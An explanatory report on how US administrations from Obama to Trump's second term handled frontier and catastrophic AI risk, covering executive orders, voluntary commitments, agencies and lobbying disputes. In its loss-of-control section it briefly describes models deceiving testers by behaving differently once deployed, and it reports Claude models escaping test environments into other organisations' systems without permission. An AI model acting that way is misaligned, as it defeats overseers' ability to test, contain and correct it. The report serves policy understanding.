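# How US administrations have treated frontier and catastrophic AI risk

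## What is frontier AI risk, and what can a president do about it?

Frontier AI risk is the danger that the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, will cause harm on a very large scale. US presidents said little about it before 2023. Joe Biden made it a subject of federal policy with an executive order in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and set a different aim. His order that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tied American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". By the autumn of 2026, however, his administration was examining new models before their release and collecting safety promises from the companies that make them. Whether that counts as a return to Biden's policy depends largely on which risks and which powers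 one considers.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Biden defined the term similarly in a 2024 directive to the security agencies, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The set of frontier models keeps changing because a model at the limit one year is ordinary the next. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clearly in the lead, and that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

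Frontier models are awkward to regulate because the models that count as frontier keep changing, and each president chose a firmer definition. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as large models trained on broad data that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that officials set through classified tests. A model that was dangerous only in biology could meet Biden's definition but not Trump's.

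Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or the failure of essential systems such as power, water or hospitals. Existential risk is the most extreme form, in which humanity ends or loses control over its own future. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and unsafe automated decisions. Biden began the 2023 order with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, and mentioned national security only at the end of the same sentence.

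### Three routes to catastrophe

Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model gave three examples of what such a model might make possible, and officials have used some version of that list since.

The first risk is biological and chemical weapons. Making one takes materials and equipment, as well as know-how that few people have. A capable model could supply that know-how by helping a non-expert choose an agent, obtain the ingredients and work out why a step failed. Biden's wording also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, but he told agencies to concentrate on biology, where an infectious agent can spread far beyond the place of its release. He also required developers of models trained mainly on genetic sequences to report to the government at a thousandth of the amount of computation that triggered reports on other models. Someone who wants to build a virus from a design will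 probably need to buy made-to-order DNA or RNA, which gives sellers a chance to check what customers order and who they are. This check is called synthesis screening.

In a cyberattack, the attacker usually finds a flaw in software, writes code to exploit it and uses that code to break in. A model that can do all of this by itself can attack a great many targets at once, which could turn hacking from a costly nuisance into a catastrophe. Trump's June 2026 order singled out rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that need help with their defences. Defenders can also use such a model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, so officials have reason both to hold it back and to get it to defenders quickly. The Center for American Progress traces the order to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

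Loss of control, which requires no attacker, occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Biden's 2023 wording covered models that could evade human oversight by deception or obfuscation, for instance by behaving well under test and differently afterwards. In his 2024 memorandum, he told government testers to check whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own or automate the building of other dangerous models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts four small, related incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission; Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar episodes. These incidents, which the companies found and reported themselves, fall far short of a system that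 nobody can stop, but the models did act in ways their developers did not intend.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) pointed out that anyone who can retrain a model can often remove these refusals with a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training. Biden's definition therefore covered models with or without safeguards.

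### "Safety" and "security"

Officials use "AI safety" and "AI security" for different things, and since 2025 the choice between them has been a political signal. In the 2024 memorandum, Biden defined AI safety as limiting harm from AI models, whether from malicious use, accidents or a model's "unintended behavior". He defined AI security as protecting the AI systems themselves, including their training data, from attack, theft and damage.

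In June 2026, Trump replaced that memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which defines AI security but not AI safety. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes an apparent shift in federal attention from AI safety to AI security. But NSPM-11 also requires the security agencies to use AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action, and this would cover a good part of what researchers call AI safety.

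The same difficulty arises with the government's main AI testing body. Biden's Commerce Department called it the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, read the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. That is a fair reading of the rhetoric, but the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the centre working on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's list of testing subjects had contained those three and "system autonomy", which is close to loss of control. On paper,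 then, the change weakened testing for loss of control, the third route to catastrophe, but had little effect on testing for the first two.

Part of the confusion is that Trump's officials often use "security" as shorthand for national security, which includes a terrorist's misuse of a model. Under Biden's definitions, misuse was a safety issue. The same test of whether a model can help someone make bioweapons could therefore count as safety work under Biden and security work under Trump.

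On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". The legal definitions did not change, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name*. Elsewhere, superintelligence typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but a federal document about "super intelligence" may concern ordinary software such as an office chatbot. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI".

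### What a president can and cannot order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the agencies he runs, and it can set them tasks and deadlines. It cannot spend money that Congress has not provided or create new penalties for private companies, and it binds a company only where an existing law already gives the president that power. Trump ended the June 2026 order with the usual clauses, under which agencies must act within existing law and available funds, and nobody gains a right to sue if they don't. Lack of money can limit what agencies do. For example, Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the department had not specifically requested money for one. A later president can also easily undo an order, as Trump did with Biden's.

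A national security memorandum works much like an executive order, but a president addresses it to the military, intelligence and other security agencies and can put part of it in a classified annex. Biden did so in 2024, and Trump promised an annex to NSPM-11. A memorandum is no more durable than an order, and one sentence from Trump was enough to replace Biden's. The White House also publishes plans, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025. New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. A plan announces intentions and has no legal force until an agency acts on it using its existing powers.

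In a voluntary commitment, companies agree to do what the government asks. This is quick, needs no law, and can cover subjects on which Congress is deadlocked, but it is hard to enforce. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising internal controls and outside audits. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it created no new regulatory requirements. Outsiders may also be unable to see what the companies have agreed to. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the White House had not made public the framework under which developers were to submit models for pre-release review, meaning government testing before a wide release.

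Procurement conditions have more force, because the government can refuse to buy from a company that rejects them. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no supplier could switch off or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. He also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expected the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. Research grants can also carry conditions. Biden used them to steer federally funded laboratories towards DNA sellers that screen their orders. A developer that can do without federal money can avoid both kinds of condition.

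Export controls bind companies whether or not they agree. Under an existing statute, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad or shares them with foreigners. The controls can also affect Americans, since a company that cannot separate its foreign users from its American ones may have to withdraw a model from both. On 12 June 2026 the department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Ten days earlier, Trump had stated in the June 2026 order that its section on frontier models authorised no mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concludes that review of new models is now voluntary in name only. The two acts are technically compatible, because the order created no licence and the department used a different power,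 but a developer deciding whether to cooperate may not care much about the distinction.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president steer private industry for national defence, such as by making companies put government contracts first or by financing the production of scarce materials. For AI, the useful part has been the power to demand information, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* places under industrial base assessments. Biden relied on the Act in 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. This let the government learn about a dangerous model but not forbid it. The power is also temporary, as it is not in the few sections that the Congressional Research Service lists as exempt from expiry. The Service's *The DPA Modernization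 Act of 2026* (2026) gave 30 September 2026 as the date on which most of the Act would lapse without renewal, and a House committee had by then voted 41 to 0 for a five-year extension.

### The agencies

Five bodies do most of the work on frontier models.

- CAISI, in the Commerce Department, is the companies' main point of contact and runs unclassified tests by agreement with them. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to such testing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).
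- The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service, handles classified tests of hacking ability, and its director decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, can give binding instructions on the defence of civilian federal networks, and helps operators of critical infrastructure to defend theirs.
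- The National Security Council (NSC) brings together the president's senior security officials, and its White House staff coordinates what the agencies do.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science, and Biden gave it the job of writing the federal framework for synthesis screening.

### Timeline, 2016 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | Barack Obama's White House publishes a report on the future of AI. |
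| 11 February 2019 | Trump signs an executive order on American leadership in AI. |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to Biden's White House. |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order. |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden signs National Security Memorandum 25, the 2024 memorandum. |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order; three days later he signs Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to AI. |
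| 3 June 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become CAISI. |
| July 2025 | The White House releases America's AI Action Plan. |
| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let CAISI test their models before release. |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order. |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces the 2024 memorandum. |
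| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. |
| August 2026 | The administration completes its voluntary framework for frontier models and does not publish it. |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. |
| 4 December 2026 | Trump defends the name "super intelligence" and adds that the technology "might be too super". |

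## Why did catastrophic AI risk enter White House policy only in 2023?

Between 2016 and 2022, three administrations published major policy documents on AI. Only Barack Obama's advisers discussed machines that might escape human control, and they advised against basing policy on that possibility.

### The documents before 2023

Obama's advisers considered catastrophic AI risk in October 2016, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They described a scenario in which machines far more intelligent than people take over critical systems, and humanity loses control of its future or dies out. In their covering letter, however, they wrote that machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years, and they concluded that such fears "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that the right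 near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, they thought the government should deal with the safety, security and privacy problems that AI already had, and fund some research on longer-term ones.

Trump's first executive order on AI, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (February 2019), directed agencies to treat AI research as a budget priority, open federal data to researchers, train workers and reduce barriers to using AI. The security threats it covered were attacks on AI systems and foreign rivals acquiring American technology. It did not address mass-casualty misuse or loss of control.

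Trump's budget director then advised agencies on regulating private companies' AI. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020) warned them against "a precautionary approach" that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard. He asked them to watch for malicious uses but focused on "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specialised tasks. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, five months earlier. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* criticised the guidance's likely long-term effect on regulation, though it called the scope reasonable.

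Biden's officials began with civil rights. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out five principles covering safe and effective systems, discrimination, privacy, explanation and access to a human alternative. Its examples came from hiring, credit, patient care and surveillance. The Blueprint applied to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, however simple or advanced the technology.

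Officials had heard the case for worrying about superhuman AI by 2016, but they thought they had time. That year, Obama's staff held a workshop on AI safety and control and invited public comments. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with superhuman AI, reproduces many of these comments. MIRI called the resulting government report "very promising" because it recommended research on long-term risks. Stephen Smith, responding for a professional association of AI researchers, told officials that most of his colleagues doubted the prospect of superintelligence. Obama thought it somewhat prudent to look for signs that general intelligence was approaching, but he spoke of it as three to five decades away, if it came at all, and told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats.

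### From ChatGPT to the Senate hearings

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Sociable's *Tech CEOs called to White House to discuss AI risks* (2023) reported that by May, ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing consumer application in history and had caught lawmakers' attention. The article listed privacy, bias, scams and misinformation as concerns.

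On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. No leading laboratory announced such a pause and the White House imposed no moratorium, but loss of control over AI had become a subject of ordinary news coverage.

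Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, assigned Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, to develop an AI strategy. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Reed began to think that spring that people might not be worried enough. He invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of Harris's colleagues to brief him. In early April, Biden told technology executives to address the risks their products posed to society, the economy and national security (Miller 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'*).

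On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, attended, as did the economic and domestic policy advisers. Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* by O'Brien and Boak. The White House's official account (2023) mentions "current and potential risks" to safety, security, rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but not biological weapons or extinction. The meeting also covered transparency, ways to test AI systems and protection from malicious actors, and all three reappeared in the companies' promises that July.

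Some of the AI industry's most powerful executives then publicly backed concerns about the most extreme risks. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it.

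Amodei gave senators a more specific warning on 25 July. He said that existing models could supply some of the knowledge needed for a biological attack, and that within two or three years they might fill in the missing steps for many more people. He testified four days after the first companies made their promises to the White House, so his testimony could not have prompted those promises, but it could have influenced the executive order that Biden signed in October.

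Officials' accounts of how Biden changed his mind are less specific. His science advisory council devoted two meetings to AI and his Cabinet discussed it at two more, Fortune (2023) reported. Reed described the president as "impressed and alarmed", but the examples he gave were mostly present harms: fake pictures of Biden and his dog, bad poetry and voice cloning. Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is an AI out of its makers' control, and Reed said it gave him more to worry about. The film is a poor explanation for Biden's change of mind, because it premiered on 12 July, when he was already alarmed, according to the account in Fortune (2023).

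### The July 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight commitments.

The companies first promised red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it could do. They would do this both internally and with independent experts, for every major public release within the scope of the commitments. They agreed to give significant attention to:

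- biological, chemical and radiological weapons;
- finding and exploiting flaws in software;
- what a model can do when connected to tools or physical systems;
- whether a model can copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

The list included hacking, loss of control and misuse for weapons. Discrimination, a central concern of the Blueprint nine months earlier, came last.

The companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for doing so. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days later. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* suggested that the White House's endorsement might also ease worries that antitrust law hindered such cooperation.

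The third promise was to protect model weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. The companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, restrict access to staff who needed it, store the weights securely and run programmes to detect insider threats. The promise did not cover a company's own decision to publish its weights, as Meta had done with Llama 2 three days before it signed.

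The other five promises were to reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-made audio and images, publish reports on models' abilities and limits, research societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then released, so the products that had caused the alarm were exempt. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The promises could then cover a smaller firm's best model yet, even if it was less powerful than GPT-4.

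The commitments had no deadlines, monitoring or penalties, and the companies did not specify a test result that would stop a release. A developer could find that its model helped with bioweapons, report this and release the model anyway without clearly breaking any of the eight promises. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered the same issues. Trump's revocation of Biden's order in 2025 did not cancel them.

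### Whether the companies complied

A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found patchy compliance. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly mention this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a precursor. OpenAI offered rewards for reporting flaws, but not for problems with the models themselves. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the laboratories, thought most companies technically met most of the commitments, partly because the wording was so loose.

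In the fullest assessment, Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, and Apple 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined that September.

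| Commitment | What Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the listed risks. |
| Information sharing | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing with the government. |
| Security of model weights | The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. |
| Outside reporting of flaws | The average score was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. |
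| Marking AI-made audio and images | The average score was 92%, but half the companies made no such models. |
| Public reporting | All 16 reported capabilities, and all but Apple reported inappropriate uses. |
| Research on societal risks | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | No company showed that it had helped citizens understand AI. |

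A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. This distinction matters especially for weight security, because publishing detailed defences may help thieves. The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 76% of the time before discussing the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

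A high score does not show that the commitments changed what a company did. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* said at the time that the companies might already be following most of them. The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and several had safety teams well before the White House asked for commitments. The scores do show how little an outsider could verify 17 months after the first signing, particularly about the promises most directly related to catastrophic risk.

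### Why the White House changed course

Public alarm and new capabilities are the usual explanations with the best documentary support. Alarm explains the timing, because ChatGPT turned AI into something voters and lawmakers used and worried about. Reed's examples of what struck Biden reflected the same worries. But people who feared plagiarism, fraud or losing their jobs were not asking for tests of whether a model could copy itself.

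New capabilities explain those tests better. The White House applied the commitments only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals. Caleb Withers, writing for CNAS (2023) three days after the signing, described an experiment in which a system built on GPT-4 planned and carried out scientific procedures, including some involved in making chemical weapons. He added that models trained on code could help find security flaws. Although these demonstrations were far from an attack, they made it harder to assume, as officials had in 2016, that broadly capable machines were decades away. Still, neither the account of the May meeting nor the text of the commitments cites a particular experiment, so the connection is an inference from what officials asked companies to test.

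The strong evidence for company influence concerns access. Four chief executives met much of Biden's senior staff in May, and officials drew up the July commitments in consultation with technology leaders. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more critical, arguing that laboratories design such commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria for judging them. It adds that the White House negotiated the 2023 terms with executives without public deliberation or authority from Congress. This involvement helps explain why the commitments were voluntary and required fairly little of the companies, but it does not establish that companies put catastrophic risk on the agenda. Altman had also publicly asked for licensing, which would have been stricter.

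The influence of organised advocacy is less well documented. Reed's meeting with Harris is the clearest link between outside campaigners and the official in charge, and donors worried about AI were also paying for policy fellows in Washington. The July text mentions neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* strongly supported the commitments, including their tests for biological, hacking and self-replication risks, but this support came afterwards and so is weak evidence of influence. It is also hard to separate the campaigners from the companies, because Altman and Amodei attended the May meeting and signed the extinction statement less than four weeks later.

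## Did Biden's officials agree on putting catastrophic risk first?

Biden's officials never publicly ranked catastrophic risk above or below present harms, and most who spoke on the record mentioned both. Outside critics and staff who spoke anonymously argued more forcefully over priorities, often about who was advising the government and who was paying those advisers.

### The two positions

Alondra Nelson and Ben Buchanan come closest to representing the two sides. Nelson, a sociologist, led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights at the White House science office. She told Northeastern Global News that the administration had arrived with "a big tech accountability agenda". She left in early 2023, months before Biden signed that year's AI order. Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had written books on hacking, joined the White House in 2021 and became Biden's special adviser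 on AI. Both made their clearest statements after leaving office.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that a core purpose of government is to manage "tail risks", meaning unlikely events that would do extreme harm, when nobody else has an incentive to do so. His examples were bioterrorism and hacking. A developer whose model helped start a pandemic would suffer only a small part of the harm, so it would probably spend too little on preventing one. Buchanan also said that the companies knew less about biology than the government did and had asked for its help.

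Another argument for putting catastrophe first is that the damage can be irreversible. Nobody can recall an engineered virus that is already spreading, whereas a court can at least free someone the police wrongly arrested, even if it can't give back the lost time. Models were also improving faster than agencies usually write rules, so waiting for proof of danger could mean acting too late. In a March 2025 podcast quoted in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Buchanan said his team was "building a foundation" for something that would arrive only after Biden had left office.

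People who put present harms first could point to actual victims. The White House text of the 2023 order refers to discrimination by AI "from hiring to housing to healthcare". Researchers can measure such harm, for example by comparing a system's error rates for different groups. In 2023 the evidence for extreme scenarios was much thinner, mostly laboratory demonstrations and expert opinion. It has since grown, at least for hacking. Buchanan cited a report in which Anthropic attributed a hacking operation to China and said AI had carried out its key parts autonomously. He disclosed that he advises Anthropic but said he had no part in that report.

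Nelson is also concerned with who gets to decide how companies build and use AI. In *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025), she rejected the idea that people need a doctorate in AI to have a say. She did not oppose testing advanced models, and had just published a paper with about 30 others on finding flaws in them. But she worried that research was becoming too focused on fixing what companies do. She has since been developing what she calls "thick alignment", which the University of Oxford (2025) described as a "richer, more inclusive vision".

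Another objection is that a focus on distant risks benefits large companies. A company can welcome tests of its next model while resisting rules on the products it already sells, and expensive tests may hurt small companies more than large ones. On cost, Buchanan replied that an unnamed chief executive had estimated that complying with Biden's reporting rules took about one employee-day a year. If the executive was right, the rules did little to shut out competitors, but that would not resolve the concern that distant risks distract from regulating current products.

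Testing a model for help with bioweapons and enforcing fair-lending law take different experts and legal powers, so an administration can do both. But the two concerns can compete for money and political attention, which are more limited. When Congress agreed to fund the new AI Safety Institute in March 2024, it provided at most $10 million.

Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, did not choose between catastrophic risk and present harms. Asked for her concerns in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), she began with chatbots that users coax into explaining how to build a weapon, then cited biased training data, wrongful arrests of Black people after facial recognition errors, and privacy. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* describes a different division, with the White House "perpetually of two minds" about safety and keeping the American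 lead.

### Harris's London speech

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris tried to join the two concerns in a speech at the US embassy in London, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She first described AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons. She said people call these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence, and that they "demand global action". She then turned to threats that already "feel existential" to many people. Her examples were a faulty algorithm that costs an old man his health plan, fake explicit images that an abusive partner uses to threaten a woman, biased facial recognition that sends a family's young father to prison, and disinformation, which she called existential for democracy.

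Harris used "existential" to mean both a threat to humanity's survival and a harm that wrecks one person's life. The second sense makes a fair moral point, since a remote danger to everyone does not make a ruined life unimportant, but it does not help an official decide how to divide a budget between the two kinds of risk. Harris said AI safety must cover "the full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

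Harris's "full spectrum" of AI risks did not include loss of control, and both of her catastrophic examples involved people misusing AI. Several of her present harms could also come from fairly simple software, which a body set up to test advanced models might never examine. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum'* reported the speech mainly as a call to look beyond existential fears.

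Harris announced the AI Safety Institute in the same speech and said developers would have to give the government their safety test results. She warned that without regulation, some companies put profit before their customers' wellbeing. She also announced that ten philanthropies had made an initial commitment of $200 million to work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Private donors were funding work on present harms too, although critics focused more on funding for work on catastrophic risk.

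In a September 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, quoted Harris's broad definition as evidence that "safety" was a pretext for controlling speech. Because the definition covered both disinformation and bioweapons, Cruz could attack the testing of models for weapons risks as part of a censorship campaign.

### Open Philanthropy, Horizon and RAND

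The most persistent complaint was that a single donor, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had tilted policy towards a focus on catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists give priority to preventing an AI catastrophe.

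In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), some worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. One Senate fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits cover such salaries. Critics in Politico's report feared that the fellows would draw Congress away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms".

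The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran a fellowship programme that Open Philanthropy had incubated and initially funded. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon worked independently of its donors, took no policy positions and refused money from anyone seeking a particular policy outcome. He also said that fellows and their host offices set the agenda, and that some of the work was on present harms, such as auditing AI tools for equity. These safeguards address instructions from a donor, but a donor can still shift a debate by paying for more people who already share its worries.

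In December, Politico reported in a second investigation that researchers at RAND, a think tank that has long advised the government, had played a key part in the 2023 order's requirements, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and a senior researcher, Jeff Alstott, had both worked in Biden's White House. Citing Politico, Cruz wrote in his letter that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

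In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre on biological and emerging threats, called Politico's tone "conspiratorial" and said that advising policymakers was RAND's ordinary work. He said his centre had no direct part in the order, though its research might have indirectly influenced some provisions. He pointed out that the companies had promised to protect model weights months before his centre reported on the subject. As for the many ties to effective altruism, he said its members had until recently been among the few people working on AI safety.

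Cruz also noted that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Strong influence could explain the match, but RAND and the White House could also have drawn on the same earlier ideas. Cruz's letter is partisan and needs to be read with some care. It wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, and it lists Matheny as a member of Anthropic's oversight trust, although VentureBeat had reported that his term would end in December 2023.

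In mid-December 2023, Democrats as well as Republicans on the House Science Committee questioned a planned research partnership between RAND and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the AI Safety Institute. According to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*, they complained that NIST had not announced a competitive process for its grants.

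The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) later reported that Matheny had used the same 1970 law to bring Buchanan into government from a Georgetown research centre that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

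Winters (2022) reports in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also indirectly paid several people at the science office, which wrote the Blueprint. The practice raises a question about private influence, but it does not clearly align with one side of the dispute. The reporting on RAND is the strongest evidence that Open Philanthropy's grantees affected a text, because it concerns actual drafts, but it does not show how much the White House would have written without them.

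### Paul Christiano's appointment

The argument spread to the AI Safety Institute in March 2024, when VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. He had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, helped develop a standard method of training them on people's ratings of their answers, and started a project for independent testing of frontier models. The employees reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources, one of whom alleged that officials had rushed the hiring.

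Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the tests Biden had ordered on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He also understood the scientists' unease, because NIST was known for careful measurement and now had to build tests for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He said the commerce secretary should reconsider an appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

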